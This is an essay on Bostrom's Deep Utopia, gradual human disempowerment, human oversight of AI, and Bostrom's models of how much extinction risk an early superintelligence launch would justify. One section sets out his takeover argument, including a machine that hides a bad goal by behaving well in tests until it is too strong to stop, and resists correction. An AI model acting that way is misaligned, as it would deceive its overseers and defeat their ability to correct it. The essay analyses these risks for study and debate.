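Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as machines, to mean how far a system gives people what they want. People keep their societies aligned explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly by being necessary. We easily overlook the implicit influence because no society has ever been without it.

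Machines that replace people in every role would remove people's influence over society. Nobody has to plan this, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps slow human commanders falls behind its rivals. Each machine may do what its owner asks while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. If that is right, Bostrom's assumption that AI is safe gives no support to his assumption that government is good.

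Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, in which governments tax the machines and pay everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state. They point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A government that distributed the wealth from AI would have great power over people who depended on its payments, and they would have little power in return because it would no longer need their taxes.

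They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have less and less influence, from a severe one. They compare the milder outcome to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with better tools for their art and a wider audience, but are marginal in the states that surround them. In the severe outcome, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford basic necessities. Entertaining virtual worlds and drugs for pleasant states of mind might still be cheap, so a person could have plenty of pleasure, which Bostrom counts as the first ring of his defence, and still be unable to afford a house.

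Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He objects that in such scenarios every feedback makes matters worse. People act on what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can bring it down, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off large social conflicts before the technology arrives.

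Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this. They expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and opinion, and they think a state with advanced AI might predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Both sides could be right about different periods. A strike works while the strikers have something to withhold, so opposition would be more effective before people became redundant than afterwards, which fits Bostrom's remark about the knots.

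Some encouraging precedents suggest that rights can outlast the need that helped to create them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Most pensioners no longer produce anything their governments need, yet many governments treat them generously, partly because they vote. But no government has yet ruled a population without needing any of its people. Norway still taxes its workers and conscripts its young people, and pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves.

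### Ruling without having anything to do

Under deep redundancy, governments would no longer need people's work, and that need is one of the things that have kept them serving people. Bostrom's utopia may still be possible. Its government might rest on a constitution that people wrote while they still had influence, or on machines built to defend everyone's interests. But these safeguards would have to work without the need for people's work that has always been there, and Bostrom doesn't describe how they would.

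Politics, which Bostrom barely discusses, might also help solve the problem of purpose. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that many philosophers have called it the most human activity, perhaps even the highest. Besides setting the rules for Alexander's climbing zones, people would have to decide who may have children, whether parents may design a child's tastes, and who gets a vote. If an upload could make a million copies of itself the night before an election, giving each mind one vote would no longer work.

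A superintelligent adviser could draft better laws than any parliament, and might predict what voters would choose if they thought about it for a year, but people could still want to choose for themselves. A law that a community debated and adopted is its own in a way that an identical law from a machine is not, much as a wedding speech has to come from the guest. Politics would therefore still have a purpose even if it produced slightly worse laws. For most people that purpose would be modest, because one voter among billions almost never changes a result.

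A harder problem is whether people who have nothing useful to do can really be in charge. To direct powerful machines, people have to know roughly what the machines are doing, check their advice and be able to refuse it. This is work with a practical purpose, so a world where people do it is not entirely post-instrumental. If they leave it to the machines, they are in charge only in name, like a constitutional monarch who signs every bill.

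People could try to avoid the work of directing the machines by deciding once, at the start, what the machines should aim for. The founders would then have directed the future, but their descendants could not improve or withdraw the instructions. Alternatively, the machines could keep studying what people want and provide it. People might be very happy, and a hedonist would see nothing wrong with this. But the machines would make the decisions, as loving parents do for their children after considering their wishes.

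Another possibility is that overseeing AI would be one of the few tasks that still needed doing. This would give the overseers a real purpose rather than one invented to occupy them, but they might not be able to do the job. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may be unable to review the decisions of complex AI systems without help from other AI, which someone would then have to check. Enhanced humans might manage better, provided their enhancements didn't come from the systems they were overseeing.

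Oversight would also be a real purpose only to the extent that neglecting it was dangerous. If machines would keep the world safe without human overseers, overseeing them would be a ritual. People would have a serious job again if safety did depend on them, but a world that a few careless officials could ruin would hardly be solved. Human direction is compatible with a post-instrumental life for most people most of the time, but probably not for everyone.

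### Humbler utopias

Smith thinks the greatest danger of Bostrom's vision is what believers might do in its name. Someone certain that paradise lay ahead could excuse anything done to reach it, like a suicide bomber who expects to go to heaven. This worry has some basis in twentieth-century history. Soviet collectivisation and China's Great Leap Forward both promised abundance, but famines followed that killed millions of people in the Soviet Union and tens of millions in China.

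Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, takes that century's turmoil as a reason to be more careful about utopias, but not to abandon them. Stephen Cave directs a centre at Cambridge that studies the future of intelligence. Researchers from Google and its AI laboratory started the DeepMind Institute, which published his essay on its site and states that its essays are not Google's official view. He argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough. If artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, will transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. He proposes a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope", and considers how such AI could help create the conditions for human flourishing.

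Creating the conditions for flourishing is a different goal from designing a finished world. People can agree that a child should have enough to eat and a good school without agreeing on what the child should live for. They can also see fairly soon whether a new school is working, and change it if it isn't. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument in 1945, urging reformers to fight the worst evils around them instead of building an ideal society from a plan.

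Bostrom starts from the end. He supposes that every practical problem is gone and then looks for what might be missing, whereas a pragmatic utopian can stop and reassess after any improvement. He explained to Greenberg why the view from the end can be so disturbing. The present world without childhood leukaemia would simply be better, but if we keep adding improvements, we eventually reach a world that no longer looks attractive, as can happen to someone who has too much plastic surgery.

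Bostrom is hardly the dogmatist Smith fears. He offers no plan for reaching utopia, and he spends hundreds of pages doubting whether it would be good, so the book is poorly suited to recruiting fanatics. His advice for moral decisions is also humble. He suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how probable it seems, then doing what the delegates would agree on after bargaining.

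We also need to ask where all the reforms lead in order to notice gradual disempowerment, which a cautious reformer may miss. Replacing tired doctors, slow officials or corrupt judges with better machines could be an improvement in each case, but together these changes could still leave people with no influence over anything.

In a proposal published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill takes a position between the two methods. Instead of working out an ideal end first, he suggests aiming for "viatopia", a good intermediate state during the arrival of superintelligence. One version is the "long reflection", an idea he developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, in which humanity would first make itself safe from calamity and then debate what the best society would be. This requires much less agreement about the good life than a utopia does, but at least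 as much political control, because somebody would have to stop impatient groups from settling the matter by force, or by colonising the nearest galaxies, before the debate ended. The debate would also give people something important to do for as long as they insisted on doing the thinking themselves.

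## How the book relates to Bostrom's earlier warnings about AI

MacAskill's long debate could take place only if humanity survived the arrival of superintelligence, and Bostrom became famous for arguing that it might not. Many readers were therefore surprised when he published a book about paradise ten years after *Superintelligence*. They have offered at least four explanations, and his earlier writings are the best evidence for choosing between them.

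### The argument of *Superintelligence*

The two most important premises come from Bostrom's 2012 paper *The superintelligent will*. The first, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips would judge everything by how many paperclips resulted. Cleverness alone would give it no reason to decide that making paperclips for ever is pointless and stop, as people often assume a sufficiently clever machine would.

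The second premise is the instrumental convergence thesis. Intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems will both achieve more if they have more computers and energy, and if nobody switches them off or changes their goals.

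In the 2014 book, Bostrom built these premises into a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People may build a machine that far outperforms them in practically every field.
2. Its intelligence would not guarantee that it had good goals.
3. Whatever its final goal, it would probably have reason to protect itself and to gain resources and power.
4. If it was far enough ahead of everyone else, people could not stop it.
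5. Nobody yet knows how to give such a machine a safe goal, or how to check that it has one.
6. So unless people solve that problem first, superintelligence could well destroy humanity.

Bostrom has two main reasons for the fifth step. A machine may follow its instructions in a way that nobody wanted. If its goal is to make people smile, for example, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Tests may also fail to reveal a bad goal, because a machine with such a goal would do best to behave well until it was too strong for its makers to stop. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops behaving well the "treacherous turn".

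The argument depends heavily on this step, because the two premises from 2012 establish less than they may seem to. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Engineers don't choose goals at random, and they now train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, which may favour goals that humans would recognise. Instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to seek power, but that reason may be very weak if the machine's only goal is to finish one translation by noon. And if people could reliably choose and check a machine's goals, they could accept every other premise and still build it safely.

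In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom supposes that people have solved the problem. He doesn't deny any of the six steps in his earlier argument. He needs the first, since his solved world depends on machines that do everything better than people, and he sets the fifth aside by imagining that people have dealt with it. The two books don't contradict each other, because in 2014 he concluded that disaster threatens unless people solve the problem, and the 2024 book is about what happens if they do.

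The happy outcome depends on the same two ideas as the frightening one. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) notes that humans are rarely willing slaves, but that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no wish to rebel. This is the orthogonality thesis applied to a welcome goal. Bostrom also argued that a machine that started out friendly would stay friendly, since a true friend doesn't want to become someone who would hurt you. A paperclip machine would resist correction for the same reason. Without that stability, people in a utopia lasting thousands of years would have to worry that the machines' goals might change.

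Stable goals would also preserve any mistakes in them. Bostrom warned in the same paper that a superintelligence might create something that looks desirable to us now but turns out to be "a false utopia", in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. In much of *Deep Utopia*, he tries to work out what those things might be. This matters for alignment because engineers who can make a machine pursue any aim still need to know which aims are worth pursuing.

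Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could leave many such questions to the machine by asking it to estimate what they would conclude if they were more intelligent and had thought for a very long time. If that worked, they would need fewer answers in advance. But they would still have to choose the machine's first goal, and he thought the entire future might depend on that choice.

### Hope and caution before 2014

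The 2003 paper is six pages long, and Bostrom describes it on his website as "cursory notes", so it supports only limited conclusions. But it discusses both of his later subjects, the dangers of superintelligence and life in a solved world. He writes that superintelligence could eliminate disease, poverty and unnecessary suffering, and let people live indefinitely. They could devote their lives to "joyful game-playing", to one another, to new experiences and to personal growth, which overlaps with much of the five-ringed defence he published 21 years later. The next paragraph describes a superintelligence that starts converting the Earth into paperclip factories.

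Bostrom ended the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought somebody would probably build it eventually if it was feasible, so humanity would face that risk anyway. If a friendly superintelligence came first, it could protect people from other dangers, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule.

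Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction and nanotechnology carries 10%. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%, because a superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 28%.

This conclusion assumes that the risk from superintelligence stays the same however long people wait. If extra years of safety research cut that risk from 20% to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 19%, and waiting would be slightly better. Taking great care may therefore conflict with moving at all possible speed.

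Bostrom dealt with that conflict in another paper from the same year, *Astronomical Waste*. He began by estimating how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling nearby space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support about 10^38 lives at a time. If each lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second. Counting only biological humans, he still put the loss at more than ten trillion potential people a second.

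Despite this apparently overwhelming argument for haste, Bostrom concluded that someone who wants the largest total of happy lives should accept almost any realistic delay that makes the future a little safer. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the probability that humanity reaches it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that future, or ten million years.

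He reached a different conclusion for people with a "person-affecting" view, who care about those who exist or will exist anyway, and see no loss if other possible people never come to exist. If nobody alive today could live to see space settled, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life, on average, from each of six billion people. Bostrom thought this would be a terrible loss, but of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. But he was unwilling to put the chance that some present people would live to see space settled below about 1%. They might then enjoy billions of years of life in wonderful conditions, so even a 1% chance could be worth an enormous amount to them.

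Most people would lose that chance by dying of old age if the technology came too late. Bostrom therefore thought that someone with a person-affecting view should give more weight to speed and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone.

He made the harm that delay does to people much more vivid in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, which he wrote in 2001 and which the Journal of Medical Ethics published in 2005. A dragon taller than the largest cathedral eats thousands of people every day. After some centuries, its subjects accept this as a fact of life and concentrate on delivering the victims on time. When engineers finally build a missile that kills the dragon, the king asks why they started so late.

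The dragon in the fable stands for ageing. The fable is a good reply to anyone who thinks death must be acceptable because it is familiar, but it is a poor guide to how fast people should build superintelligence. Superintelligence might kill everyone, while the missile used against the dragon was never likely to kill everyone in the kingdom.

*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) is written in the voice of the reader's possible future self, who asks the reader to help bring it into existence. The narrator urges people to secure their lives against ageing and disease, expand their minds, and raise their well-being, and defines guilt in Utopia as the knowledge "that we could have created Utopia sooner". But the narrator also warns that "fools will build fools' paradises", and advises people to be cautious about re-engineering their emotions until they have the wisdom to do it properly. They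 should pursue a better life but change course if they notice signs of harm.

The letter's narrator has no doubts about how to fill its time or whether its life has a point, but Bostrom devotes much of *Deep Utopia* to those doubts. He had therefore become more cautious about the value of utopia by 2024, which fits poorly with the view that he was a pessimist who became more hopeful.

*Superintelligence* also has hopeful passages, though they take up little of the book. Bostrom estimates how many happy lives the reachable universe could hold. If a single tear of joy stood for all the happiness in each life, he writes, the tears would fill the oceans again and again, and it is really important to make sure that they are tears of joy. In a later chapter he repeats that people who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to hurry, since almost everyone now alive will otherwise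 be dead within a century. At the end he hopes for a "compassionate and jubilant" use of everything the universe offers.

Few people remembered the book for these passages. The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that he starts from "a real fascination with all the cool stuff that technology can do", rather than from the idea that technology undermines human dignity.

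### A break with his past work

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Bostrom became famous for asking what happens if technology is really bad, and that *Deep Utopia* "breaks from his usual oeuvre" by asking what happens if it is really good. Headline writers emphasized the contrast more. The Big Technology Podcast titled a 2024 interview *AI's Doomsday Philosopher Says Maybe It'll All Be Totally Fine*. In a headline that May, WIRED described Bostrom as a man who had made the world fear AI and was now asking what would happen if it fixed everything.

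Alexander's remark is right about what made Bostrom famous. It is also fair if "usual" means the years around 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a paper on existential risk, and a model of how competitors in a race to build AI might skimp on safety. But over his whole career he has written both hopeful work and warnings. In 2008 he published *Letter from Utopia* and co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which 26 experts examined threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

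The continuity extends to single sentences. When Alexander describes the bliss available in a deep utopia, he quotes the line about tears of gratitude that would make rivers overflow. The same sentence appears in Bostrom's 2020 revision of the *Letter*.

Some readers had also taken *Superintelligence* (2014) as a case for holding AI back. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, understood Bostrom to be arguing that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps limit work on it to a few approved researchers. In the book's last chapter, Bostrom put more emphasis on strategic analysis, research into controlling AI, and building a capable group of people to do both. Anyone who read the book as Goertzel did would naturally see a later book about the benefits of superintelligence as a reversal.

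There is little sign that Bostrom now considers AI less dangerous, although the headlines also suggest this. On his website, as it stood in August 2026, he writes that humanity could have used the years since *Superintelligence* to prepare, but "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips". He finds it unclear whether people can prepare in time. Journalists also continued to treat him as a prophet of doom. In September 2025, the news site Futurism covered his latest interview under the headline *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025). The article's news was that he thought the world was on track towards AI as intelligent as people, and that the speed of progress impressed him.

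### Two halves of one subject

Bostrom presents the books as complementary. He told WIRED in May 2024 that the risks of AI were getting far more attention than they had ten years earlier. He said that the leading AI companies now had groups working on alignment and that political leaders had begun to take notice. He thought people had put far less effort into working out where humanity should go if it avoided disaster.

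This is a reason for one philosopher to change subjects, and it doesn't imply that the danger has passed. If thousands of people are looking for ways to control AI and hardly anyone is asking what to do with it afterwards, the next good book may be more useful on the neglected question. This reasoning is also consistent with what Bostrom told Greenberg, that most people's effort should still go into reaching a good world at all. But the amount of attention alignment gets is a poor measure of progress on it. Someone who thinks it is still far from solved, as Bostrom's joke about potato chips implies, could reasonably say that Bostrom, the best-known author on the subject, was still needed there.

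The dates only partly fit his explanation. He worked on the book for six years, so he must have begun in about 2018. By then, some AI companies had safety teams, and his earlier book had helped make AI safety respectable. But most of the public and political attention came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when he was well into the writing. That attention could explain why he thought 2024 was a good time to publish, but it explains less well why he started. A simpler reason, suggested by his earlier work, is that he had been interested in utopia for at least twenty years.

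Bostrom has also described himself in interviews as a "fretful optimist". An optimist can be someone who expects things to go well, or someone who thinks they *could* go extremely well but may doubt that they will. *Deep Utopia* is evidence of the second kind of optimism, since Bostrom sets aside how likely a solved world is. We therefore can't tell from the phrase whether he thinks the chances have improved since he published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

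This reading fits the texts best of the four, though "two halves" suggests two arguments of the same kind. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* for a conclusion that people could act on, but in *Deep Utopia* he mostly explored what would be valuable in a world that nobody has reached, and declined to defend a thesis about it.

### An attempt to stop fear from going too far

In his review on the Bayesian Investor blog, McCluskey guessed at a more strategic motive. He wrote that Bostrom was describing his hopes "presumably" to reduce the risk that fear of AI would lead to something like the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels after which humanity outlaws thinking machines.

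Bostrom has reason to fear a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI. He counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and such a ban might well amount to that. In his 2003 paper on AI ethics, he also expected superintelligence to protect people from other technologies, and a ban would remove that protection. He has less reason to fear a temporary pause, since the argument of *Astronomical Waste* allows for very long delays if they make the future safer.

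The timing makes McCluskey's guess less likely. Hardly anyone in power was proposing to stop AI in 2018, so preventing a ban was probably not Bostrom's original motive, though it may have become one as public alarm grew.

The book would also be an odd way to calm fears about AI, since someone with that aim would probably argue that AI is less dangerous than people think. McCluskey found "little reassurance" in the book that humanity can reach utopia safely, and wrote that Bostrom has no answer to whether people are wise enough to create it. A writer could instead give people hope by describing a future too attractive to give up. McCluskey thinks such a vision is needed, because it is hard to steer towards a good future while thinking only about bad ones, but he judged that Bostrom's falls short emotionally. The much shorter *Letter from Utopia* would give people more hope than this book,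 which spends hundreds of pages on whether utopians would be bored.

*Deep Utopia* might still give a reader who had only ever imagined AI ending in extinction some idea of what people would lose under a permanent ban, even though that wasn't Bostrom's main aim.

### An early sign of support for moving faster

The newest interpretation comes from Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics. Bostrom's website quotes his praise of *Superintelligence* as possibly the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and mostly favours building superintelligence soon. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), called the paper a shock to those who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

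Häggström then looked for earlier signs and found one in an interview Bostrom gave to Jonas von Essen in October 2025. In a footnote, he suggested that, in retrospect, *Deep Utopia* was "perhaps" another. He made clear that Bostrom still thought AI could plausibly cause human extinction and had not joined those who would welcome machines replacing people. On Häggström's account, Bostrom now thinks the possible gains justify a large risk.

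*Deep Utopia* bears on the size of those gains. If life in a solved world were empty, we would have little reason to hurry towards it, so an argument that it could be very good removes one objection to haste. But that argument supports haste only if we also adopt a particular view of whose lives count.

The trade-off between speed and safety in *Astronomical Waste* does not depend on how good utopia is. If each year of utopia has value *V* and the future lasts a billion years, a delay of *d* years loses *d* × *V*, while one percentage point of extra safety gains ten million × *V*. *V* cancels out, so the break-even delay is ten million years whether utopia is pleasant or glorious. A better utopia therefore gives no extra reason to hurry to someone who wants the largest total of good lives. The answer changes for a person who would otherwise have about 40 ordinary years left. She would be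 foolish to risk those years for a small improvement, but the better the life on offer, the larger the risk she might reasonably take to get it.

*Deep Utopia* supports developing superintelligence quickly only when combined with a person-affecting view. Bostrom had already explained why that view favours speed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and he repeated the point in *Superintelligence*, the book that made him famous for caution. Häggström could therefore find earlier signs of the 2026 paper in those two works than in *Deep Utopia*. In the 2024 book, Bostrom supposes that the transition to superintelligence has already gone well, so he has little reason to discuss how soon people should attempt it.

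Häggström's surprise is still understandable, because Bostrom had for years given much more prominence to the argument for safety. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* used a cautious estimate that Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would therefore save 100 million lives on average. Häggström recalls feeling "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take this literally as a guide to policy. The earlier calculation gave almost all the weight to people who do not yet exist. He feels the same unease about the 2026 paper, but there he worries that leaders will take too much risk for the sake of people alive now.

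Someone who believed both calculations would have to decide how much weight to give each perspective. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom set out what follows from each and did not say that either was the whole of morality. In 2026 he worked out the person-affecting perspective in detail and left the other for later. Häggström objects that Bostrom is responsible for this choice, since readers may act on the half he has published.

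The stakes of that choice have also risen. In 2003, Bostrom said only that people had no good reason to consider the chance of superintelligence within their lifetimes negligible. By August 2026, his website described its birth as "presumably not very far off".

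## How much risk a good future would justify in Bostrom's 2026 paper

If superintelligence is close, people now alive may live to benefit from it or die because of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk of extinction they should accept for their own sake. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but can expect to live only a few more months without surgery. He thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because anyone who declines to play roulette stays safe, while about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

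Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Human extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, a loss with no counterpart when a patient dies in surgery. Bostrom leaves this loss out because he takes the person-affecting view throughout the paper, counting only people now alive. He had planned another analysis from an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might exist in future, but in a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he admits that this work "might never get done". He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status, although such minds could make up most of the population of a solved world.

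### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. Bostrom considers this figure cautious, because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people.

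If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years on average, compared with 40 if nobody launches. Launching gives them more years on average as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula also allows for better or worse lives. If a constant fraction *m* of people die each year, they live for 1/*m* years on average. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is worth q0/m0 quality-adjusted years, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × q1/m1. Launching is therefore better if

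*x* < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

The doubts about purpose, interest and meaning that Bostrom raised in *Deep Utopia* affect this result through q1. He calculates the limit for lives as good as today's, twice as good and ten times as good. He also considers a much smaller gain, in which people live for another 60 years instead of 40. He doesn't consider lives worse than today's, which someone who thinks redundancy would ruin life should expect. The last two rows of the table, which are not his, apply his formula to such lives.

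| Quality of life after launch | Highest acceptable risk if people live 1,400 more years | Highest acceptable risk if people live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as good as now | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Equally good | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Half as good | 94.3% | None |
| One-tenth as good | 71.4% | None |

If people live for 1,400 years, halving their quality of life lowers the limit on acceptable risk by only three percentage points, because those years are still worth 700 good ones. If they live for 60 years, the same loss makes even a perfectly safe launch a mistake, because those years are worth only 30 good ones. Doubts about the quality of life in utopia therefore matter most when the gain in years is small.

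They also matter more if life gets worse as it goes on, as Bernard Williams thought it would. Suppose life after the launch started as good as it is now but lost 1% of its quality each year. By Bostrom's formula, 1,400 years would be worth about 93 years at today's quality, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 57%. If life lost 3% a year, they would be worth about 32, which is less than the 40 that people already have, so no risk would be acceptable. Bostrom could reply that people able to redesign their minds would stop the decline. But the case of Peer, who was blissfully happy carving table legs, shows why critics might accept that engineers could keep people happy and still doubt that their lives were good.

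The formula also requires q1 to be positive, so it leaves out lives that are worse than death. Several people who discussed the paper online thought this was a serious gap. One feared that whoever controlled the machines might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of servitude were as bad as 1,400 ordinary years are good, each percentage point of servitude risk should count as much as two percentage points of extinction risk.

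### Waiting for a safer launch

If people launched later, safety research might reduce the risk in the meantime, but some people would die while they waited. In Bostrom's basic model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. At first, another year of waiting removes about five percentage points of risk, which is easily worth a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. The same tenth removes less and less as the risk gets smaller. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19%, and waiting any longer costs more than it gains. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

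(1/*r*) × ln[p0 × (m0 + *r*)/(m0 − m1)],

where p0 is the starting risk and *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it (about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10% a year).

The 97% limit is the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. But if research can cut the risk by a tenth each year, waiting is better than launching now whenever the risk is above 19%.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately, because waiting achieves so little. If it falls by 90% a year, they should wait just 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. With no progress, they should launch immediately even at a 95% risk, but never launch at 99%.

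Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in stages. The table shows how long it is best to wait at different starting risks if the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Version of the model | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| Discounting the future by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
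| Discounting, with life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns to a longer life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year the further away it is. At 3% a year, Bostrom's model implies that 1,400 years count as about 33, and the 40 years people already have count as about 18. The risk limit for launching now rather than never therefore drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting also makes the quality of utopia much more important, which Bostrom doesn't point out. Someone who discounted at this rate and expected life to be half as good afterwards should refuse even a perfectly safe launch.

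A bad enough utopia can remove the case for launching, but making a good one even better adds little reason to hurry. Bostrom notes that it would make little difference if life after a launch were 10,000 times better instead of a few times better, because by then people's main concern would be to reach it alive, and waiting for a safer launch can help with that. With 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, his model implies that no future, however good, would justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%.

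The last row of the table assumes diminishing returns from extra years of life. Ten extra years seem to matter more to someone who expects to live for 30 than to someone who expects 1,390. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He uses a curve from health economics on which doubling a lifespan multiplies its value by about 1.67. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept almost a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which seems more than most people would risk. Under this version of the model, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50%, people launch when it is still 21%.

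The assumed death rate also makes the waits too short. A rate of 2.5% a year fits an average of 40 remaining years, but it is much too high for the next few years, because most people alive are fairly young. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. If we put that rate into his basic model, with risk falling by 10% a year, the risk above which waiting is better than launching now drops from 19% to about 6%. The correction matters less for long delays, because death rates among people now alive would rise as they aged, but a delay of a year or two would lead to only about a third as many deaths as the model implies.

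### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. He divides the wait into the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Safety researchers have to guess what the system will be like until it exists, but after that they can test it directly and use it in their research. He therefore expects rapid progress that soon slows. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

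At those rates, less than four months of work cuts the risk by about 30%, and 1.3 years nearly halves it. Progress then slows so sharply that 1.3 years is often the best length for the pause. For example, if AGI were available today, a 1.3-year pause would be best whether the risk started at 20% or 50%.

If much of the safety progress has to wait for the finished system, people also have a reason to build it sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, launching today would carry a 20% risk, and safety work reduces that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. Bostrom calculates that people should skip the five years if they could, then pause for 1.3 years before launching. They would still launch 3.7 years earlier than with neither the skip nor the pause. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop AGI quickly but launch it carefully.

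He also models safety tests, which would let people base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance. If AGI is five years away, nobody can speed it up, and people don't know how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The improvement is small partly because he assumes weak tests, which a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

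The burst of safety progress is a plausible assumption, but Bostrom offers no measurements to support it. The advice also depends on somebody being able to pause. He likes the idea of the leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. But he says that lead is only a few months. A pause that short would capture the fastest gains and miss many of the rest. If competition prevented any pause, companies that had hurried to AGI would have had less time for safety research.

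Governments could impose a longer pause, but Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development might move into secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban. He thinks a brief agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs might avoid some of these dangers.

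### Consent to the operation

Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent," which surgeons normally need from their patients, and finds the omission shockingly elitist. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

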